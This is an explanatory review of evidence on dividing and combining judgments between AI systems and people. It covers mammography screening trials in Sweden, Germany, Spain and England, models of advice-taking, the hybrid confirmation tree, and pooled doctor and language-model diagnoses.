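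The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists learned how accurate the AI was, or that they stopped checking it carefully. Death rates among patients stayed about the same, but this does not show which explanation is right, because radiologists could agree with the AI more often without their diagnoses becoming better or worse. The researchers plan to use the system's gradual introduction across sites to estimate its effect on radiologists' diagnostic skill and on patients' health.

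## Dividing mammogram reading between AI and radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues only calculated what would happen if a hospital divided chest X-rays between AI and radiologists. Breast-screening programmes in Sweden, Germany and Spain have tested similar divisions on mammograms from hundreds of thousands of women. In most of these tests, screening with AI found more cancers than two radiologists did, and radiologists often had far less reading to do. But people took part in every arrangement, including the one closest to AI alone.

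### Double reading

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to screening every 18 to 24 months. According to *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram, in line with European guidelines. Neither sees the other's verdict. If both consider the images normal, the woman gets a letter saying so. If either sees something suspicious, radiologists hold a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall her for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy.

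The discussion matters because the first readers flag many more women than have cancer. At one Stockholm hospital, they flagged 74 of every 1,000 women. After discussion, the hospital recalled 29 of the 74 and found cancer in four or five.

AI can replace one of the two radiologists, or both of them at the first stage. It can also sort the mammograms, so that its score determines whether two radiologists, one or none will read each of them. The least radical option is to use AI as an advisor that marks suspicious areas while radiologists still decide every case. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 publications, treats this option as a separate category.

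### ScreenTrustCAD: four combinations of readers

The Stockholm figures come from the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) describe in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists and a commercial AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing the others' verdicts. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, it went to a consensus discussion.

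This design let the researchers compare four combinations of first readers on the same women. To score AI alone, for example, they counted only the women whom the AI had flagged, then looked up what had happened to them:

| First readers | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Recalled without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 | 1,379 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 | 1,295 |
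| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 | 615 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 | 1,447 |

One radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women. For every 100,000 women, replacing the second radiologist with the AI would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 discussions. Even if each discussion took two radiologists five times as long as an ordinary reading, the discussions would take only as much work as about 16,000 readings.

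AI alone found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, a difference that could easily be due to chance (−7% to +4%), and cut recalls by 47%. The AI and one radiologist together found 15 more cancers than AI alone but recalled 680 more women who did not have cancer, or about 45 for each extra cancer. Whether the team did better than AI alone therefore depends on how many false alarms are acceptable to find one more cancer.

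The comparison also depends on the score at which the AI flagged a mammogram, which the researchers chose to suit an AI working alongside a radiologist. With a lower threshold, the AI would have flagged more women and perhaps found more cancers. The trial cannot show whether AI alone would have matched the team's 261 cancers if it had recalled as many women as the team did.

### The people behind "AI alone"

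In the AI-alone arrangement, no radiologist would look at the 94% of mammograms that the AI did not flag. Two radiologists discussed each flagged mammogram, using the images, the patient's medical history and the AI's marks. They decided not to recall 2,301 of the 3,162 women whom the AI had flagged. A programme that recalled everyone the AI flagged would have called back almost twice as many women as two radiologists reading without AI did. The low number of recalls therefore depended on both the AI and the radiologists who checked its flags.

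The discussions also differed from those in a programme where AI was the only first reader. When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, the radiologists knew that two colleagues had seen nothing wrong. Dembrower and colleagues think this made the radiologists more likely to dismiss the case, which would make the AI look worse at finding cancer than it was. Without that knowledge, radiologists would probably recall more of the women flagged by AI, so there could be more cancers found and more false alarms than the table shows.

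Only women the hospital recalled had further tests, so a cancer all three readers missed does not appear in any of the four results. The trial also covered just one hospital, one make of X-ray machine and one AI system, whose manufacturer paid some of the costs.

### MASAI: sorting by risk

ScreenTrustCAD gave every woman the same set of readers, but in the Swedish MASAI trial the AI's score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. On a scale of 1 to 10, images scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings, so the trial combined division of labour with advice.

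MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results. The detection rates in the first row come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis:

| Result | With AI | Double reading |
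|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, so about 1.5% of these women had a false alarm in each group. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises the interim results published by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in which radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.3%.

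*Interval cancers* are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. They were the trial's main outcome, because a programme that finds more cancers at screening should leave fewer to appear later. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%. They did not show that AI lowered the rate, although AusDoc's headline implies that it did.

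Sensitivity did rise significantly. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

This figure can rise even if no interval cancers are avoided, because it increases whenever screening finds more cancers of any kind. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, or 0.6 at the favourable end of the confidence interval. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years if screening had missed them.

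Some of these cancers may otherwise have been found at the next screening, at a later stage, so finding them early could help the patient. Others may never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. There were fewer large interval cancers with AI (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These counts are encouraging, but the researchers present them as descriptive only. In Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, Lång calls for studies of later screening rounds and of cost-effectiveness.

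### PRAIM: normal tags and a safety net

The German PRAIM study was much larger but not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose, one mammogram at a time, whether to use software that included AI. The software did two things:

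- *Normal tag*: it labelled the least suspicious mammograms as normal, which came to 57% of the total.
- *Safety net*: it picked out the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist had already judged one of these normal, an alert marked the suspicious area and asked for a second look.

A mammogram belonged to the AI group if at least one of its readers used this software. Some radiologists preferred to use it for mammograms tagged as normal and to read the others with their usual software, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers therefore adjusted for the AI's rating and for which radiologists had read each case:

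| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjusted gain in detection is 17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%). Subtracting cancers from recalls leaves about 31 false alarms per 1,000 women with AI and 33 without. The adjustment turned a clearly higher recall rate with AI into a slightly lower one. The AI group contained more mammograms tagged as normal, which should have reduced its recalls, so the most likely reason for its higher unadjusted rate is that the radiologists who used AI most also tend to recall more women. Several other methods of adjustment gave similar results, but none can rule out unrecorded differences between the groups.

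More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Detection of invasive cancer rose by 7.8%, which could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom worked for the company that makes the software, acknowledge that AI might add to overdiagnosis.

Recalls prompted by the safety net led to a cancer diagnosis far more often than recalls that overrode the AI's normal tag. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the safety net's 2,233 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than three recalls per cancer. The other reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway. In the same group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the AI had tagged as normal and found 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls per cancer.

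PRAIM did not reduce the number of readings, but radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest. Part of that difference may exist without AI, because images with nothing suspicious are probably quicker to read. PRAIM also calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

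### Why assigning cases can work better than advice on all of them

Dividing the work makes sense when the AI's score identifies cases where a person has little to add. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the half of the mammograms with the lowest scores contained only 21 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Radiologists reading that half would look at about 24,000 mammograms for each cancer they found, compared with 170 across the whole programme. Even a few false alarms per 1,000 mammograms would outnumber the cancers found in that half.

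The low-scoring half also contained 342 interval cancers, 19% of the total, so a low score does not guarantee health. Leaving the mammograms in these cases unread would not have made this worse, because radiologists had found nothing in them.

When AI advises on every case, the result depends on how well the radiologist judges each piece of advice. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists double-read 758 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and then held consensus discussions. They found 16 cancers only with AI advice and 39 only without it, so sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% with the advice. Specificity rose from 67% to 86%, so they were right more often overall. But a screening programme already clears about 98% of healthy women, so specificity has much less room to improve there, and missing a cancer is a more serious error than a false alarm.

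ScreenTrustCAD and PRAIM limited how AI could mislead a radiologist. In ScreenTrustCAD, the first readers never saw the AI's verdict, so it could not lead them to dismiss a suspicious finding. PRAIM's safety net appeared only after a radiologist had judged the images normal, so it could help them catch a missed cancer but could not cause them to dismiss one. This avoids the false reassurance that seems to have led mammogram readers to miss cancers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues.

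PRAIM's normal tag had no such protection, and it may have done some harm. Radiologists found 13 cancers per 100,000 tagged mammograms in the AI group, compared with 23 per 100,000 in the group where nobody saw the tag. These rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers in groups that were not randomised, so the difference is weak evidence of harm. If the difference is real, a person who glances at an image already labelled normal provides less of a check than you would expect from the number of readers.

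### What trials without an AI-alone arm leave open

MASAI and PRAIM did not test AI alone, so they can show augmentation (the team outperforms radiologists alone) but not synergy (the team also outperforms AI alone). MASAI's team reached a sensitivity of 80.5%, and the published results are compatible with AI alone reaching 75% at the same specificity, which would make the team better than the AI, or 85%, which would make it worse.

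The best evidence on dividing mammogram reading between AI and radiologists is a study by Leibig and colleagues, which Eisemann and colleagues cite as the basis for PRAIM. The AI decided the cases where it was confident and referred the uncertain ones to radiologists. This combination did better than either the AI or the radiologists alone. But the study reanalysed old mammograms, so it could not show how radiologists would behave if they knew that the AI had already removed the easy cases.

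Trials keep people involved for practical reasons. Dembrower and colleagues note that if AI were the only first reader, no doctor would see most mammograms, which raises questions about who is responsible for mistakes, whether the public would accept it and how new radiologists would be trained. They also think such a system would first have to take account of earlier mammograms and current symptoms.

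Pooled trials do not yet show how much AI adds even to ordinary double reading. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, detection was 22% higher with AI in the non-randomised studies (interval 8% to 37%). It was 13% higher in the three studies that were randomised or compared readers on the same women (interval 17% lower to 55% higher). Those three studies used AI in different ways, so their average is a poor guide to the effect of any one arrangement.

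### Trials and decisions in 2026

The Spanish AITIC trial went further than MASAI and PRAIM by leaving some mammograms with no human reader. Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared this approach with double reading in 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Under the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, radiologists would read only the mammograms that the AI scored above 7.

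Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8%, and the researchers could not show that the increase stayed within the limit they had set. PRAIM's calculation had predicted that a similar policy would reduce recalls by 15%. The two programmes used different software and thresholds, but the contrast is a reason to test such a policy on real patients before relying on a calculation.

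AI can also direct expensive MRI scans to the women most likely to benefit, without replacing a mammogram reader. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, AI picked out women whose mammograms looked normal but whose risk of cancer seemed high. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that those who then had an MRI scan had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower.

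England wants more evidence before it changes its breast cancer screening. In November 2026 it launched EDITH, a £10 million trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The National Health Service will change how it reads mammograms only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the current method, as 张 (2026) reports in the Xinhua article *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*.

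The EDITH trial randomly assigns each woman's mammograms to be read either by two experts without AI or by at least one expert using it (University of Warwick, *EDITH Participant Information Sheet*, 2026). Its results could therefore justify replacing the second radiologist, but the trial has no group in which AI reads alone.

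## Combining independent human and AI judgments

In double reading, two radiologists judge each mammogram separately. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues tested a similar arrangement for yes-or-no decisions in general. A person and an AI judge each case independently, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In all ten datasets the researchers examined, this was more accurate than having the AI advise a person. But where advised people did worse than the AI alone, this arrangement did too, though by a smaller margin.

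### A model of advice-taking

Berger and colleagues describe AI as advisor with four numbers:

- *p* is the person's accuracy without AI.
- *q* is the AI's accuracy.
- *h* is how often a person who is wrong switches to the AI's right answer.
- *f* is how often a person who is right switches to the AI's wrong answer.

A low h means underreliance, and a high f means overreliance. The team ends up with the right answer if both parties had it from the start, if the person had it and kept it, or if the AI had it and the person switched:

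team accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − f) + (1 − p)qh

Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. Across the ten datasets, people adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and in 20% of those where it was wrong. With those rates, 100 cases turn out like this:

| Before the person sees the advice | Cases | Team right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 56 |
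| Person right, AI wrong | 14 | 11.2 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 24 | 8.2 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75.4 |

The team scores about 75%, five points above the person and five below the AI. To beat the AI alone, it has to correct more of the AI's errors than it discards of the AI's right answers:

p(1 − q)(1 − f) > (1 − p)q(1 − h)

In the example, the person corrects 11.2 of the AI's errors but discards 15.8 of its right answers. If the person still adopted wrong advice 20% of the time, they would have to adopt right advice more than 53% of the time for the team to outperform the AI alone.

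A more accurate AI is harder for a human-AI team to beat. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the person is right and the AI wrong in only 3.5 cases out of 100, while the AI is right and the person wrong in 28.5. To match the AI alone, a person who adopts right advice 90% of the time would have to reject about four-fifths of the wrong advice.

The model assumes that people never change their answer when the AI agrees with them. It also assumes independence, meaning that the AI is equally likely to be right whether the person is right or wrong. Independence tends to fail in practice because some cases, such as blurry images, are hard for both the person and the AI.

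The condition still applies when human and AI judgments are not independent, if measured shares of cases replace the products of probabilities. In the ten datasets, the person was right and the AI wrong in about 13% of cases, and the AI was right and the person wrong in 21%. People therefore corrected the AI in about 10% of all cases and rejected its correct answer in about 14%, which would put the average team's accuracy three or four percentage points below that of the AI alone.

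### Accepting more advice, or judging it better

People could raise h simply by accepting more advice, but f would rise too. To separate willingness to accept advice from skill at judging it, Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise:

discrimination = z(h) − z(f)

bias = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Discrimination is zero if people accept right and wrong advice equally often. Bias is positive if they tend to reject advice whatever its quality. Acceptance rates of 34% for right advice and 20% for wrong advice give a discrimination of 0.43, which is weak, and a bias of 0.63 towards rejection.

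If discrimination in the example stays at 0.43 and only the bias changes, a person with no bias either way would accept 58% of right advice and 42% of wrong advice, and the team would score 78%. With the best possible bias, the person would accept about 93% of right advice and 85% of wrong advice, and the team would score 80.4%. More trust could therefore close the team's five-point gap with the AI, but it would add almost nothing beyond that. To beat the AI by a useful margin, people would need to be much better at telling when it is wrong.

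### The hybrid confirmation tree

The alternative is to stop asking people to judge advice. Andersen and colleagues proposed the *hybrid confirmation tree* in *Confirmation trees* (2023). It has three steps:

1. A person and an AI judge the case without seeing each other's answers.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that answer is final.

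At least one person always supports the final answer, which matters where law or ethics requires a human decision. If both people have accuracy p and all the judgments are independent, the accuracy is:

tree accuracy = pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q

With p = 0.70 and q = 0.80, this gives 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83%. The tree is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, so it achieves synergy, which advice did not.

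This is the advice formula with p in place of both h and 1 − f. In disagreements where the AI is right, a tiebreaker who is right 70% of the time sides with it 70% of the time, compared with 34% for people taking advice. In disagreements where the AI is wrong, the tiebreaker rejects its answer 70% of the time, compared with 80% for people taking advice. The 36-point gain outweighs the 10-point loss, especially since the AI is right more often than it is wrong.

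The example needs a second person in 38% of cases, so it uses an average of 1.38 people per case. A majority vote of three people, with the third consulted only when the first two disagree, would use an average of 2.42 people per case and score 78%.

The tree overrules the AI only when two people in turn disagree with it. That helps only if two such people are more reliable than the AI, which under independence means:

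[p / (1 − p)]² > q / (1 − q)

People who are right 70% of the time meet this condition if the AI's accuracy is below about 84%. If the AI is 95% accurate, each person would have to be right more than 81% of the time.

The tree does badly when people are little better than guessing. In an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine were right 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI. The formula gives the tree an accuracy of 69.5%. Two people in a row would disagree with the AI in about 24% of cases, and the AI would be right in most of those cases.

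### Testing the tree on ten datasets

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on 41,809 human judgments from earlier experiments. The tasks were spotting skin cancer and bowel lesions, classifying reviews, checking headlines, detecting deepfakes (with data from Groh and colleagues' experiment) and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, the researchers simulated the tree by taking answers that people had given without AI, forming every possible pair of first person and tiebreaker, and adding the AI's answer. They then compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

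The tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The gain ranged from 0.2 points on beer reviews to 6.6 on hotel reviews, and was about 4.6 points on deepfakes. The table shows how often each arrangement reached the right answer after a disagreement:

| Disagreement | Share of cases | Person who sees the advice | Tree's second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
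| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

The tree did much better in the more common situation and much worse in the rarer one. If the judgments were independent, the second person would be equally accurate in both. The drop from 71% to 47% suggests that cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too, so the tree misses more of the AI's errors than its formula predicts.

At these rates, the tree would roughly match AI alone on average. Disagreements that the tree resolved correctly would make up about 21% of all cases (0.71 × 21 + 0.47 × 13), as would disagreements in which the AI was right. The comparison varies widely by task, because the AIs' accuracy ranged from 52% on headlines to 87% on hotel reviews. Where advised people already did better than the AI, the tree increased their lead.

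Part of the tree's advantage comes from extra human work. The tree required a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, while AI as advisor always used one person. The study did not test a version of AI as advisor in which a second person also saw the advice, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from independent judgments and how much from the additional person.

An organisation can limit the cost by saving its best people to settle disagreements. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without AI, the researchers ranked them by their accuracy without it. With a tiebreaker from the top third, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points when the first person was from the bottom third and by 5.6 points when both were from the top third. With a tiebreaker from the bottom third, the tree did one to three points worse than AI advice. A clinic could therefore have trainees judge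 every case and senior doctors settle the disputed ones.

People given AI advice with explanations were usually still less accurate than the tree, which did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three, all involving hotel reviews. The tree's largest shortfall, six points, was against a group that saw the AI's verdicts and a statement of the AI's accuracy. The hotel-review results fit the advice-taking model, since people who can barely do a task themselves gain most from accepting more advice. The model also correctly predicted which arrangement would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons.

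A tree used in practice might perform differently from one calculated from these datasets. The people in the datasets did not know that anyone had disagreed about a case, but a tiebreaker would know that every case was disputed. Knowing this could make tiebreakers more careful, or lead them to guess which answer came from the AI. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, the researchers suspected that radiologists dismissed some of the AI's flags because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing wrong. A first reader might also take less care if someone else will settle the difficult cases. A trial could test for these effects by mixing disputed and undisputed cases and hiding the earlier answers.

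### When people and AI make the same mistakes

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the tree with groups of people on six datasets covering skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection, rearrest prediction and political forecasting. Only the deepfake data were also among the ten datasets. The tree beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points while using 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It also beat majority votes of 15 people. But the AI alone beat the tree on all six datasets, including the rearrest data, where the AI was only slightly more accurate than a single person.

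The researchers attribute this to correlation between the judgments, which they measure with Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance given their accuracies, and 1 when they always agree. Berger and colleagues also extended the tree's formula to allow for correlation. In the earlier example, people are 70% accurate and the AI is 80% accurate. If kappa is 0.3 between the two people and 0.2 between the first person and the AI, these fairly mild correlations reduce the tree's accuracy from 83% to 78%, which is below the AI's.

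In five of the six datasets, people agreed with one another more than with the AI. This helps explain why replacing one member of a human group with an AI was so effective, because the AI was less likely to repeat the others' mistakes. It also shows the tree's weakness, which is that the tiebreaker is another person and so tends to repeat the first person's mistake when the AI is right.

The tree has a practical advantage for tasks such as cancer screening, where misses and false alarms are not equally harmful. An organisation can trade one against the other without retraining its staff, by changing the score at which the AI calls a case suspicious. If the AI flags every case, the final answer is "suspicious" when either person calls the case suspicious. If it flags none, both people have to. Scores between these extremes give intermediate balances of missed cancers and false alarms.

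### Pooling the diagnoses of doctors and language models

The best evidence that combining independent judgments can produce synergy comes from open-ended diagnosis. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on each other's cases. Doctors had submitted 40,762 answers, each with one or more possible diagnoses. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each to rank its five most likely diagnoses.

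A computer program then combined the lists. It first matched each diagnosis to a code in a standard medical vocabulary, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" counted as the same answer. Each diagnosis then earned points from every list that included it:

points = weight of the doctor or model / position in the list

A first choice counted twice as much as a second choice. The researchers set the weights for models and doctors using one-fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Each model had its own weight, but all doctors shared one because many had answered only a few cases.

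An invented case shows how this can produce the right answer even when no doctor or model ranked it first. A patient has a blood clot in the lung. A doctor lists a heart attack first and a clot second, one model lists pneumonia and then a clot, and another lists an inflamed heart lining and then a clot. With equal weights, a first place earns one point and a second place earns half a point, so the clot gets 1.5 points and each of the other diagnoses gets one. The clot scores highest because it is on all three lists, while each wrong diagnosis is on only one.

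If both models had put pneumonia first, it would have had two points and won. Zöller and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another more than with doctors, particularly when they were wrong, so adding a doctor can help more than adding another model.

Groups that combined doctors and models were the most accurate. Adding one doctor improved the accuracy of each of the five models, and of all five combined, even though four of the five were more accurate than the average doctor. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual doctor listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. Doctors left it off in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those.

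Open-ended diagnosis suits this method because there are thousands of possible wrong answers, whereas everyone who gets a yes-or-no question wrong gives the same answer, so wrong votes add up as easily as right ones. A vote between one person and one AI also can't improve on the better of the two, because the vote with the greater weight always wins. The ranked lists avoid this by showing which other diagnoses each doctor or model considered plausible.

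The gain in ordinary practice would probably be smaller. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their educational value, which may have left out the simple cases doctors see every day, and the researchers regard their improvements as an upper limit. They also scored the pooled list itself, but if a hospital gave that list to a doctor who made the final decision, the doctor could still reject a right answer. The study did not examine treatment or whether staff and patients would accept such a system, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*.

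### Whether the gain survives stronger models

Doctors added the least to the best of the five models, and all five are now well behind current models. The best one missed the right diagnosis in 34% of cases, and a doctor could supply it in roughly 10% to 13% of all cases. If a newer model missed only 10% and doctors supplied the same share of the missed diagnoses, they would help in 3% or 4% of all cases, and probably fewer because the missed cases would be harder.

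A more accurate model should also get more weight. If all judgments are independent, two people who are each right 70% of the time and agree with each other outweigh an AI with 80% accuracy. It takes four such people, all in agreement, to outweigh an AI with 95% accuracy.

Tests with newer models have found little or no gain. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to more than 420 online participants and to GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5. The questions tested specialist knowledge, reading of long documents and lie detection. For each question, a rule chose between the person's answer and the AI's based on how confident each was. The rule scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone and 49.9% for a majority vote of the participants.

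People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for combining their answers would have scored almost 78%. The actual rule achieved very little of this possible gain because GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone, a difference of less than one correct answer on the 122 test questions. People improved mainly by adopting the AI's correct answers rather than by catching its mistakes. Experts might have caught more mistakes than the online participants did.

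People's mistakes still differ from those of newer models. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared groups of people with two models on questions about AI safety topics such as deception and bias. People's errors correlated less with a model's (0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (0.60). If the right answer were always chosen when either party had it, people and a model would together have scored 78% to 79%, but the two models only 75%. However, rules for choosing between the answers added little to the better party's score.

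Combining independent human and AI forecasts can also fail to improve on the AI's forecast alone. For *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked 346 managers, three trained investors and a range of language models to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Fundraising was still under way, so nobody could look up the results. The researchers scored each forecast by how closely its ranking matched the final one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The best human scored 0.45 and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. Neither crowds of forecasters nor human-AI teams beat that model.

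The lack of a gain is unsurprising when one forecaster is so much better than the other. An equal average of forecasts with scores of 0.74 and 0.45 would beat the better one only if the two forecasts had a correlation below about 0.3. The correlation may well be higher when people and models read the same project descriptions. Giving the model more weight would make the average less likely to do worse than the better forecast, but the person's knowledge would then contribute less.

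## Choosing between a person, an AI system and a team

The managers in the crowdfunding study could not improve on the best model's forecasts, which were far more accurate than theirs. In other experiments, people improved on a stronger AI, mostly where they did not make the final decision on every case. These patterns can help an organisation choose an arrangement, but they have enough exceptions that it also needs to test its own people and AI on its own cases.

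### The cases compared

The table covers the main experiments from the earlier sections. The third column lists facts about each case that only the person had, not general skill.

| Case | Stronger alone | What only the person knew | Arrangement | Beat the person? | Beat the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | AI | Nothing | AI as advisor | Yes | No |
| Bird pictures | Person | Nothing | AI as advisor | Yes | Yes |
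| Deepfake clips | AI | Almost nothing | AI as advisor | Yes | No |
| Cloned voices on calls | AI | Nothing | AI as advisor | Yes | No |
| Diagnosis, first GPT-4 trial | AI | Nothing | Chatbot | No clear gain | No |
| Treatment decisions | AI, slightly | Nothing | Chatbot | Yes | About equal |
| Difficult diagnoses, AMIE | AI | Images and tables | AI as advisor | Yes | No |
| Chest X-rays | AI, over most radiologists | Patient's history, in some conditions | AI as advisor | No | Probably not |
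| Online orders, established products | AI | Promotions and other news | People in two of six steps | Yes, over all products | Yes |
| New bicycles | AI | Experts' market knowledge | Model uses experts' forecasts | Yes | Yes |
| Car parts, earlier experiment | Not tested | News from suppliers | Merchants can veto | Not tested | No |
| Car parts, later experiment | Not tested | News from suppliers | Merchants change forecasts, algorithm chooses stock | Not tested | Yes |
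| Fact-checking | AI | Own knowledge | AI decides where confident | Yes | Yes, narrowly |
| Mammograms, Stockholm | About equal | Medical history, at the discussion | Separate readings, then discussion | Yes | More cancers found, more false alarms |
| Pooled lists of diagnoses | AI, for four of five models | Nothing | Program combines separate lists | Yes | Yes |

In the seven cases where the AI did better than people alone and a person made every final decision, no team clearly beat the AI. Teams did beat a stronger AI in four cases, which were forecasting demand for established products, forecasting demand for new bicycles, fact-checking and pooled diagnosis. In those four, either an algorithm combined the human and AI contributions or people could act only on certain items or steps.

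Limiting people's influence does not guarantee that a team will outperform the AI alone. In the phone-call experiment, the team did worse than the detector even when it used the detector's answer for every case the person was unsure about. The hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second person settles disagreements, did worse than the AI on all six datasets in one of its two tests. Giving people extra information does not guarantee a better result either. Doctors using AMIE could see images that the model couldn't, but they still scored lower than the model.

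### Seven medical datasets

The counts in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* show more exactly where teams of doctors and AI gained or lost. In all seven datasets, doctors answered first, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns count the times a doctor kept an answer that the AI contradicted:

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Team | Doctor was right | AI was right |
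|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart recordings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

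Teams of doctors and AI outperformed both doctors alone and the AI alone only in the three datasets where doctors did at least as well as the AI. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, is based on only 12 images.

The paper considers yes-or-no decisions by a team that always keeps the answer when the person and the AI agree. It proves that the team beats both of them if and only if it is right more than half the time when it follows the person in a disagreement and more than half the time when it follows the AI. In all seven datasets, teams were usually right when they followed the AI against the doctor, but in four they were usually wrong when they followed the doctor against the AI.

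The researchers found that, in the four datasets where this failure occurred, doctors whose first answer was right kept it against a wrong AI 85% to 91% of the time, but doctors whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's right answer only 16% to 41% of the time. The main problem therefore seems to be that doctors rejected correct advice. The researchers instead suggest a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Having to commit to an answer first may have made the doctors more reluctant to change it.

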